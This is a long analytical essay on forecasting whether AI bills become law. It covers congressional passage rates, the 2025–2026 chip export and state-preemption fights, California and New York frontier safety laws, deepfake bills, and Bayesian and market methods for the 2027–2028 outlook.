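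The gap is larger in state legislatures. According to *Describing the Data*, a chapter in an online study of state bills, about a quarter of introduced bills pass when one party controls the legislature, compared with roughly 10 percent when control is split, a ratio of about 2.5. The gap in Congress should be smaller, because many state legislatures pass bills by simple majority, with no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote hurdle.

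Volden and Wiseman's figures allow a rough check on the Senate. Of the Senate bills that reached the House, 55 percent became law on their own in 2017–2018 and 64 percent in 2021–2022, both under unified government, compared with 46 percent in the divided Congress of 2019–2020. Three Congresses are too few to prove much, and the figures cover all bills, most of which are not partisan.

Curry and Lee are more skeptical in *Non-Party Government*, which examines votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016 and the fate of each majority party's agenda from 1985 to 2016. They found that the coalitions behind new laws are nearly as bipartisan as in the 1970s. In an article for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, they add that 90 percent of landmark laws since 2010 had the support of most minority-party members in at least one chamber. They conclude that divided government matters much less for a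 party's success than people expect.

Curry and Lee's article reports that roughly 90 percent of laws pass the House with majorities of both parties, and more than 95 percent with the votes of over a tenth of the minority party. At those rates, if a Congress enacts 274 laws, about 27 would pass the House over the opposition of most of one party, and fewer than 14 with the votes of a tenth of the minority or less. Those few laws would also have to include the majority's other partisan priorities and the budget bills that can pass the Senate on a simple majority, which leaves little room for messaging bills.

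These findings are consistent: a unified government enacts somewhat more major laws, but mostly ones that some of the opposition can accept. A doomed bill therefore needs more than a favorable election to pass. A forecaster should also look for members of the other party who would vote for it or might stop resisting, because without any of them it will probably fall short of the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, no matter who is president.

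### Laws inside other laws

So far, a bill has counted as enacted if it became law on its own or in a form its supporters recognized. Volden and Wiseman used text analysis to find bills whose language Congress placed in larger packages, such as annual spending bills, the farm bill and the defense authorization act. The number of Senate bills that got past committee and became law this way rose from 36 in 2017–2018 to 102 in 2021–2022.

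A tracker that misses bills enacted inside other bills would have missed 23 percent of the successful Senate bills in this group in 2017–2018 and 38 percent in 2021–2022. This trend also explains most of the fall in the share of bills that died in the Senate. Negotiators put more of the bills into packages, but the bills did not pass the Senate more often as separate measures. This fits the finding by Casas and colleagues that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

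By Gelman's definition, a bill that becomes law inside another bill in the same Congress wasn't doomed, so an analyst who classifies bills before the Congress ends may have to reclassify some of them. A doomed bill can still become law inside another bill in a later Congress, but this is hard to detect because the sponsor may have left, the bill number will have changed, and the later package may include only two pages of a forty-page bill.

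When only part of a messaging bill becomes law, it matters which part. Matching text shows that some language survived, but a negotiator may have kept a study and dropped the mandate that was the bill's main purpose. Counting that bill as enacted would overstate how often messaging bills succeed, but ignoring it would miss that the sponsor got something. A sensible compromise is to score the main operative clause and the rest of the bill separately.

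Credit for a law can also go to a different member. The campaign finance law of 2002 is known as McCain–Feingold, after the two senators who fought for it for years. But President Bush signed the House version, whose official sponsor was Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican. Anyone who checked only whether the senators' own bill was enacted would have recorded a failure.

Tracing a law back to its sources is difficult even for specialists. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress* describes a later study in which Gelman tried to do it for seven landmark laws, and the title suggests that some origins could not be traced. Volden and Wiseman note that 54 House-passed bills died on the Senate floor in 2017–2018 after clearing a Senate committee, and 24 did in 2021–2022, but many such bills became law in a later Congress. These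 were not messaging bills, and a forecaster should expect them to come back far more often than messaging bills do.

### Conditions for conversion

A forecaster can multiply the chance that a bill's party gains control of government by the chance that the bill is then enacted. Suppose a party holds a floor vote on a doomed bill and has a 40 percent chance of controlling the House, the Senate and the presidency at some point in the next six years. If the bill is among the party's leading ideas, Gelman's ceiling suggests it would have around a 10 percent chance of enactment under that government, or 4 percent overall. Adding 4 percent for the chance that a substantial part of it becomes law in a larger package, under any government, brings the total to about 8 percent. These inputs are guesses, but no reasonable choice of them makes a typical messaging bill likely to become law.

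The effects in the table are differences between groups of bills, and several overlap, so a forecaster should not multiply them all together.

| Condition | Size of the effect, where known | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The bill gets past committee | From about 2% at introduction to 31–47% for Senate bills | Well measured, but mostly selection |
| The House passes it | 35–40% become law in some form | Well measured; partisan bills should do worse |
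| The party wins unified government | About 1.4 times as many landmark laws; about 2.5 times the passage rate in state legislatures | The direction is likely for major bills, but Curry and Lee think the effect is small |
| Some of the other party supports it | About 90% of laws pass the House with majorities of both parties | Strong, though it describes laws, and doesn't give the odds for a bill |
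| The party held a floor vote on it while it was doomed | Gelman says the odds are much better, but the typical bill still fails | Part effect, part selection |
| Allied interest groups back it | Unknown for later enactment | Plausible; groups also choose bills with good prospects |
| The party has settled what the bill would do in practice | Unknown; Ledbetter fits and health care repeal is the counterexample | Based on a handful of cases |
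| A larger package can carry it | Adds 7–18 percentage points for Senate bills past committee and 7–12 for House-passed bills | Well measured, and rising over the three Congresses |

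## AI proposals that died, returned or became law

Attaching a bill to a larger package improves its chances, but negotiators can still remove it in the last week. They removed two AI proposals from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 as Congress finished it in December 2025. The White House opposed one, a limit on AI chip exports, and President Trump had asked for the other, a ban on state AI laws. Both returned in 2026 with different texts. Comparing these attempts, along with those of a few state and deepfake bills, shows which early evidence deserved weight.

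### Chip exports in two defense bills

The GAIN AI Act, led by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required chip companies to offer their most advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. In October 2025 the Senate passed it as part of its version of the defense bill, by 77 to 20. Because senators were voting on the whole bill, the tally is weak evidence of their views on chips. The House version did not include the proposal, so negotiators had to settle the question in private.

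Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against the measure with White House backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text came out on December 7 without it. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its stronger chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. The House's silence and the president's opposition had predicted the outcome better than the Senate's text.

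Within two weeks, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, announced the replacement, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in a committee release, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). The administration would have to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China, Russia and four other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale. The bill would also require that such sales not reduce the supply of chips for Americans, which kept GAIN AI's aim but dropped its rule about who buys first.

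The 30-day review was weaker than it sounded because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval to block a sale. The president could veto that resolution, and the president's own administration would have approved the sale. Congress has reviewed arms sales in the same way for decades. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. An analyst should therefore have expected the first version of AI OVERWATCH to delay and publicize sales more often than it blocked them.

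The sponsor list was a stronger signal than the text. All six cosponsors named in the release chaired a House committee or subcommittee, and Mast's own committee would handle the bill. The committee approved it 42 to 2 the next month. The tracking service BillTrack50 later listed Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, as a cosponsor, along with Democrats including Gregory Meeks, the committee's most senior Democrat. But their support didn't show what the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls in that chamber, would do. A bipartisan Senate version reached that committee on April 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

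Like GAIN AI, the bill was then added to the annual defense bill, this time in the House. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) dates its inclusion in the fiscal 2027 defense bill to July. The House passed the defense bill by 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, and Warren was pressing Trump to keep Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, out of the negotiations. At that point, a forecaster had good reason to expect a repeat of 2025.

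### The chip bills in early December 2026

In November, reports described an undisclosed relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. The executive was suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. Members of Congress responded by calling for new export limits and for oversight of the Commerce Department, which licenses chip sales, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. Many Republicans signaled support for tighter rules, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

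On December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, shortly before opening a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called it a significant endorsement of measures that committee members wanted in the package. Faisal, relying partly on Bloomberg, went further, describing Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills. As of December 4 negotiators had not released the final package, so none of the three was law.

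The AI OVERWATCH Act had become stricter since its introduction. By Faisal's account, it would now bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, a clause backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. Neither provision appeared in Mast's release a year earlier. Other advanced chips would still face the 30-day review.

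The second measure, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing, so companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML could service restricted machines in China, but only with US permission.

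The changes roughly match what each company stood to lose. Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling licensed H200s there, so a ban on the next generation would not reduce its current sales. Three days before the hearing, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software, which made the second bill's main duty less of a burden. ASML expected about a fifth of its revenue for the year to come from China, and negotiators relaxed the clause that hurt it most.

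The scandal does not explain all of this, because AI OVERWATCH was in the House bill four months earlier. But Scott's committee had held the Senate version for seven months before he endorsed it. The scandal therefore probably mattered most in the final bargaining, where GAIN AI had failed.

Trump could still object. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants its military spending. Trump usually does sign defense bills, but he vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over users' posts, and Congress overrode him. The House's 2026 bill also includes the SAVE America Act, a Republican bill on voter eligibility, according to Ripon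 Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). If negotiators drop that act to win Democratic votes, Trump may have a reason to object that is unrelated to chips.

His public comments during the hearing were mild. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he asked for a "strong, tough, and concise" investigation of Nvidia and wanted Huang to carry on if it found nothing important. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, and he expected concessions on both sides. That estimate looks low if Faisal is right that every necessary lawmaker had agreed, but it means someone close to the issue still saw at least a one-in-three chance of a repeat of last December.

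Support for these bills is weak evidence that a legislator is concerned about loss of control of AI. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott calling AI a race that the country must not lose. Warren said that she would fight for aggressive AI regulation in the next Congress, but that Americans agreed about chips regardless of their views on regulation. A coder using the labels described earlier would put both opening statements mainly under competition with China.

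The bills are better evidence about a few individuals. Banks lost in 2025 to a company that, he told Huang, had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, and he introduced a stricter one the next year. Warren has backed chip limits throughout. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows her at a September press conference with Chuck Schumer, pressing Trump over his talks with the Chinese leader. The press conference alone would show only her position, not how high a priority it is. Scott's agreement is stronger evidence than his speech about slamming doors, because a chair who lets bills under his committee's jurisdiction into someone else's package gives up the chance to bargain over them.

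In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to keep the chip rules out of the defense bill. People who dislike a rider often ask for a "clean" bill because it lets them oppose the rider without arguing about its merits.

### Preemption after the moratorium vote

Supporters of preemption tried again about four months after the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that leaders were considering the defense bill as a vehicle, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, either in that bill or in a separate one. Democrats objected, as did some Republicans, including governors and state attorneys general. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption.

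This attempt had a must-pass bill to carry it and the support of the president, the House leadership and much of the technology industry. But it offered no federal rule to replace the state laws, and the summer's vote had suggested the Senate would want one. That vote would have been a better basis for a forecast than the number of powerful supporters.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works by pressure:

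- The Attorney General had to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous.
- States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- Two White House advisers had to draft legislation for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

Under the last item, the draft was not supposed to override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or how state governments buy and use AI. Child safety was one of the subjects that had turned Marsha Blackburn against the moratorium, so the White House had probably learned from that fight. The order is strong evidence of the president's priorities, since he used his own powers after Congress had twice refused. It provides little evidence about Congress, whose members did not have to act.

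The 2025 moratorium included no federal duties to replace the state laws it covered. In 2026, the June draft, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' September draft all combined an override of state laws with duties on developers. None had become law by the time Lori Trahan revised her bill in November. Supporters have kept returning to preemption, so it is clearly a priority for some of them, and the added duties suggest that they believe the earlier versions could not pass.

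### Frontier safety laws in the states

State legislatures have gone through more complete cycles than Congress. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Wiener bargained over the bill throughout the summer, and in August he dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. By the standards used to identify messaging bills, these concessions suggest that he wanted the bill to become law.

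Both chambers passed California's SB 1047 comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The best warning of the veto was Newsom's own remark at a technology conference that month that the bill might have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. California's legislature has not overridden a veto since around 1980, so in practice the governor's decision matters more than the legislators' votes.

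Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 were a poor guide to the bill he signed next. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and warned that smaller specialized models could be just as dangerous. Exactly one year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also applies only to models above a computing threshold and puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its coverage meets his objection no better than SB 1047's did. The difference that could explain his signature is in what the two bills require companies to do.

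Wiener's second bill began in early 2025 with protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster, two parts of SB 1047 that had drawn little criticism. Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and their June report favored transparency and incident reporting. Wiener added requirements for both in July. That version also required outside audits from 2030, but he removed that requirement before the final votes.

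New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's executive order. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the next year. The text Hochul signed banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the 2026 amendments removed that ban, so anyone who coded the signed text would have recorded a duty that never took effect.

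| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan, made public at least in part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| No release of a model with unreasonable catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
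| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

The duties to write a plan and report incidents survived every round, but the clauses that could have stopped a company from releasing a model never did. The maximum fines also fell sharply. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the limit for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

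Sponsors could reasonably think the surviving clauses are worth having, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the plan it publishes. However, the company decides what the plan says, within broad requirements. The state learns about the risks but has little power over whether the company takes them.

Illinois's SB 315 may have gone further. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act listed it with SB 53 and RAISE among the state laws they meant to override, and the override covers transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. California and New York had both ended up without an audit requirement, so the mention of audits presumably refers to Illinois. If so, a clause that Wiener gave up in 2025 appeared in a state text in 2026, and bills don't always get weaker over time.

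### Two bills on deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a deepfake bill, shows how a bill with little opposition can die because of the package it is attached to. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in 2024, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December. House leaders then put it in a year-end spending package, which collapsed after Elon Musk and Trump, then president-elect, attacked the package for reasons unrelated to the bill. Congress passed a shorter package without the bill, which died when that Congress ended.

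The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025 with nearly the same text. By then Republicans had taken the Senate and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which handled the bill. The Senate passed it in February, Melania Trump campaigned for it in March, the House approved it almost unanimously in April, and President Trump signed it in May. Besides the new crime, the law requires online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse this requirement to get lawful material removed, but Congress did not change it.

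The early evidence was accurate in this case. The text was short, the sponsors came from both parties, no senator objected, and the proposal first failed for reasons unrelated to its contents. An analyst who recorded only "died in the 118th Congress" would have greatly underestimated its chances on the second attempt.

The DEFIANCE Act has had nearly the same support in the Senate but less success. It would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, sponsored it, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in July 2024. The bill died because the House never took it up. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent again on January 13, 2026, shortly after Grok, a chatbot owned by Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualized images of real people on a large scale. The bill then went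 back to the House.

Durbin's bill passed the Senate twice without a recorded vote, but the House did not take it up. TAKE IT DOWN may have fared better partly because some Republicans who support criminal penalties dislike creating new ways to sue. The bills' backers may also have mattered, since TAKE IT DOWN had the support of the committee's chairman and the first lady, while Durbin was a retiring member of the minority.

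### What the survivors had in common

People often attribute an AI proposal's success to four features: attachment to a must-pass bill, a narrow duty, the committee chair's consent, and the lack of a strong veto threat. The cases support some of these explanations better than others.

| Proposal | Must-pass vehicle | Narrow duty | Chair or leaders agreed | President or governor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
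| GAIN AI, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Opposed | Dropped |
| Preemption, late 2025 | Yes | No | No | In favor | Dropped |
| AI OVERWATCH and two other chip bills, 2026 | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by Faisal's account | No known veto threat | Undecided on December 4 |
| SB 1047 | No | No | Yes | Doubtful, then vetoed | Died |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | Yes | Open to it after expert advice | Law |
| RAISE | No | After the amendments | Yes | Signed on condition of changes | Law |
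| TAKE IT DOWN, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attacked the package | Died |
| TAKE IT DOWN, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, the sponsor was chair | In favor | Law |
| DEFIANCE | No | Yes | In the Senate only | No known veto threat | Passed the Senate twice |

Of the four proposals in the table that were attached to must-pass bills, three failed and the fourth was still pending. All three laws in the table passed as standalone bills. Yet Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam found that most of what Congress has enacted on AI went through defense bills. Both can be true because most AI clauses in a defense bill are routine instructions to the Pentagon that few people outside the committee hear about. Riders become well known when someone powerful opposes them, and those riders are the most likely to be dropped.

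A "narrow" bill seems to be one that burdens few people, whom its supporters can identify in advance. Narrow bills can still be strict. TAKE IT DOWN sends people to prison, and the chip bill bans a class of sales outright. SB 1047 wasn't narrow in this sense because open-source developers and small companies feared that it would eventually reach them, even though its thresholds excluded nearly all of them.

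The successes differ from the failures most clearly in whether the people who could stop the bill agreed to it, but that agreement is also the hardest feature to observe in advance. For GAIN AI and preemption, the main evidence that the leaders had not agreed is that they took both out. Newsom's remark about a chilling effect looks like a veto threat now, but in September 2024 many observers thought he might sign. Someone who fills in the table after the outcome is known will tend to find the feature that explains it.

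### Why famous cases mislead

On a strict count, the table's nine rows contain perhaps five independent cases, which is too few to estimate the effect of even one feature, let alone four. GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH are two rounds of one dispute, and so are the two TAKE IT DOWN attempts. New York rewrote RAISE to resemble California's SB 53, so those two successes are not fully independent.

Looking only at the bills that became law can also mislead. Suppose legislators introduce 200 AI bills, 150 of them impose narrow duties, and four become law, all of them narrow. Narrow bills would then have a 2.7 percent chance of becoming law (4 in 150), compared with 2 percent for all bills. Even if narrowness made no difference, four bills picked at random would all be narrow about 32 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). If three of the four laws had copied one another, leaving two independent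 cases, the figure would be 56 percent.

The failed proposals in the table are also unrepresentative, because they are famous for nearly succeeding. SB 1047 reached the governor's desk, and GAIN AI passed the Senate inside the defense bill. A typical failed bill never gets a hearing, like most of the 25 that Steptoe listed as merely introduced in August 2026. Many of those have narrow duties and face no veto threat, because they have never been close enough to passing for a president to respond.

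A fairer test would take a complete list of AI bills on a fixed date, record the four features before any outcome is known, and check the results two years later. Steptoe's list could be a starting point, though the firm chose which bills to include. Until someone runs this test, Gelman's work on doomed bills and the passage rates by stage are a safer basis for a forecast than the features of a few bills that people remember.

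## Combining conflicting evidence into a forecast

A forecast can start from the rate at which bills pass, but that rate is the same for a bill to ban superintelligence and a bill to require incident reports. The forecaster then has to adjust the estimate using evidence about the particular legislator or proposal, and some of that evidence will conflict. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability, lets the forecaster combine weak and strong evidence instead of relying on one piece.

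The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the question: whether it concerns a position, a priority or enactment, when it closes, and what would count as a yes.
2. Set a base rate from comparable cases before studying this one.
3. Group the pieces of evidence that come from a single decision or event.
4. Give each group a likelihood ratio by asking how often it would appear if the claim were true and how often if it were false.
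5. Turn the base rate into odds, multiply by the ratios, and turn the result back into a probability.
6. Check who controlled the agenda. If a legislator never had the chance to produce some kind of evidence, its absence should not count against them.

Some conflicts disappear once the analyst separates a legislator's positions from their priorities. For example, John Thune's support for guardrails is consistent with his failure to schedule a vote on them, because supporting a policy doesn't mean prioritizing it.

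### The arithmetic for one senator

Suppose the question is whether binding AI testing is a top priority for a particular senator, meaning that she would give up another important goal to get it. All the numbers here are illustrative. If one in four of the 42 senators whom Amram graded A or B would make that trade, that is about 10 of the 100 senators, so the starting estimate is 10 percent.

| Evidence | How often, if testing is a top priority | How often, if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
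|---|---|---|---|
| Press release warning about AI risk | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Alarmed findings in a bill | 48% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Binding testing clauses in a bill | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Concessions at markup to save those clauses | 40% | 10% | 4 |

The last row compares only senators whose bills reached a markup. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. If the four pieces of evidence were independent, the analyst could multiply all the ratios:

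1/9 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 2 × 4 = 1.6, and 1.6 / 2.6 = 62%

But the first three pieces are not independent, because the senator's office wrote the press release, the findings and the clauses for the same announcement. Once she has a bill with binding clauses, a press release is almost certain whatever her priorities are. Suppose that among senators with such a bill, 99 percent of those who make testing a top priority issue a release, compared with 94 percent of the others, and that 84 percent and 80 percent respectively include alarmed findings. The release and the findings then each have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05, and the combined ratio for the three pieces is 2 × 1.05 × 1.05, or about 2.2, instead of 3.6.

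1/9 × 2.2 × 4 = 0.98, and 0.98 / 1.98 = 49%

Counting one announcement three times adds 13 points. The concessions get their own ratio because she made them months later, in a different setting, and gave something up by making them.

The next step is to check whether the chair scheduled a markup. If not, the legislator had no chance to make concessions, and the estimate stays at 20 percent, which is what the bundle alone supports. If there was a markup and she gave up the clauses without resisting, a likelihood ratio of 0.5 would lower the estimate to 11 percent, about where it started.

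The base rate matters even more than the grouping. The same evidence raises a base rate of 5 percent to 32 percent and a base rate of 20 percent to 69 percent. An analyst's extra time is therefore probably better spent finding comparable senators than refining the likelihood ratio for a press release.

### Rules for common conflicts

A bill with alarmed findings but weak clauses should count as a weak bill, because the findings took no effort to defend, while companies could have fought a strict clause. The exception is a bill that follows a stronger version. Someone who read only California's SB 53 would have underestimated how much Scott Wiener prioritized AI risk. He had already sponsored a stronger bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

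Forceful statements without a bill are evidence of a member's position but little else, because a member who cares enough to use staff time usually has a draft within a few months. The exception is members who bargain in private. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, for example, had no bill in September 2026, though they were doing more than most sponsors. Before marking down a member for having no bill, an analyst should check for reports that the member is in talks.

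A strong bill that has had no committee work is weak evidence that its sponsor prioritizes the issue. Its text shows what the sponsor would choose if nobody else had a say, but the sponsor has never had to defend any of it. The exception is a sponsor in the minority or without a seat on the right committee, who may have tried everything available. A missing markup will be stronger evidence of low priority for Richard Blumenthal in 2027 than it was in 2026, because his own party will then run the committees.

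A yes vote on a package is almost no evidence about any one clause, because the member had to accept or reject the whole package. The vote becomes useful when the member also acted on the clause separately. Tim Scott's agreement to let the chip bills into the defense bill is much better evidence about his view of those bills than his later vote on the defense bill will be.

A sponsor who amends away the core of a bill probably still cared about it but wanted a law more than that clause, since someone who only wants attention has no need to give anything up. The exceptions are when the chair made the cut, or when the remaining text does so little that the sponsor is keeping only the title and the credit. What the sponsor does next, when free to choose, often shows which explanation is right. For example, Lori Trahan accepted an override of state laws in July but gave states their power back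 in November, when she was writing without a Republican partner.

### Statistical models of bill passage

Researchers have also tried to forecast bills with statistical models, which keep forecasters from picking ratios that give the answer they want. Tae Yano, Noah Smith and John Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, used about 52,000 House bills from 1993 to 2010. About 13 percent survived committee, so always guessing failure would have been wrong about 13 percent of the time. A model that used facts about the sponsor and the committee did slightly better, and adding the bill's text lowered the error rate to about 10 percent.

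*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2017) predicts which bills become law. Of nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, 2,513 did. Nay trained the models on earlier Congresses, predicted every bill in the next one, and repeated this up to 2013–2014. Context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority, predicted enactment better than text for newly introduced bills, but text predicted better when the models used the latest version of each bill. Using both was always best. Newer text may predict better partly because a bill usually gets a new version only when somebody has moved it forward.

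Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge these models. You could predict that every bill in Nay's data would fail and be right 96 percent of the time without identifying any bill that became law. It is more useful to check whether bills that a model gives a 30 percent chance of becoming law are enacted about 30 percent of the time.

Later work has moved on to state bills and individual votes. Vlad Eidelman, Anastassia Kornilova and Daniel Argyle (2018) used more than a million state bills to predict which would get floor action, and improved accuracy by an average of 18 percent over simple baselines for each state. In *Political Actor Agent* (2025), Hao Li and colleagues had language models play House members to predict roll-call votes from the two Congresses of 2021 to 2024. A language model's training data may include information about past votes, so a test on votes held after the model's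 release would be more convincing.

These models can't answer most questions about AI law because they score one bill at a time. Suppose a model gives each of 40 bills on frontier AI a 1 percent chance. If the bills would all pass or fail together, the chance that at least one becomes law is 1 percent. If Congress would pass at most one of them, the chance is 40 percent. The model's output is the same in both cases. It also can't score a bill until somebody releases the text, and sponsors often do their most important bargaining before that.

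### Prediction markets and scored forecasts

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price is roughly the probability they assign to it. Markets can combine information that no single analyst has. Users of Manifold, a play-money site, traded on whether Governor Newsom would sign SB 1047. He vetoed it, but one outcome can't show whether a market forecasts AI laws well.

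Two problems with prediction markets matter especially for AI bills in Congress. The first is wording, since a contract on "AI regulation" could pay out on a law such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has no connection to frontier models. The second is the time until a contract settles. Suppose a contract on a frontier law by the end of 2028 trades at 8 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 2 percent can buy the opposite contract for 92 cents and collect $1 two years later, a return of about 4.3 percent a year. If a government bond pays the same, the trader has no reason to make the trade, and the price stays at 8 cents. Prices therefore tend to overstate the chances of unlikely laws with distant deadlines, unless the exchange pays interest on the money.

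Forecasters usually score themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 25 percent forecast scores 0.06 if the event doesn't happen and 0.56 if it does.

Pundits' forecasts from September 2026 have been accurate so far. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year". John Kennedy told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible, certainly before the midterms and likely in the lame duck. No frontier law had passed by early December. But base rates alone would have led to the same predictions, so their accuracy is little evidence of skill. Brendan Steinhauser's estimate of up to 65 percent for the chip measures will be a better test, because the outcome was uncertain when he gave it.

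### Fixing the question for 2027 and 2028

This section forecasts whether the next Congress, which runs from January 3, 2027 to January 3, 2029, will enact binding duties on frontier developers. To count, a law must require these companies to take safety measures, such as publishing and following a safety plan, reporting incidents, or submitting to testing or audits, and must set a penalty for refusing. Chip export limits, deepfake rules, electricity rules and conditions on government contractors don't count. A law that passes in 2028 counts even if it takes effect later.

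Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers a reasonable starting point for defining the companies covered. Its definition includes anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26-operation threshold, counting any later substantial modifications. A law that identified the largest developers by their spending would count too.

A Democratic victory in 2028 could make a frontier AI law much more likely, but the new president would not take office until January 20, 2029, too late for this question's closing date.

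Other efforts to impose binding federal rules on technology companies give a better base rate than the 2 percent passage rate for introduced bills, since the question is whether any bill on the subject succeeds. From 2019 to 2025, members pushed seriously for rules on data privacy, children's online safety, competition among platforms, liability for users' posts, TikTok's ownership, stablecoins (digital currencies with a fixed value) and sexual deepfakes. Counting each subject once for every Congress in which it was a live issue gives about 20 attempts. Three of them, the TikTok, stablecoin and deepfake bills, became law, a rate of about 15 percent. Another analyst's list would differ somewhat, but the failure of the privacy bills alone is a good reason not to start much higher. All three successful bills also had the president's support, which a frontier bill lacks.

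### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. They will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them, and about 260 of the 435 House seats. They need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

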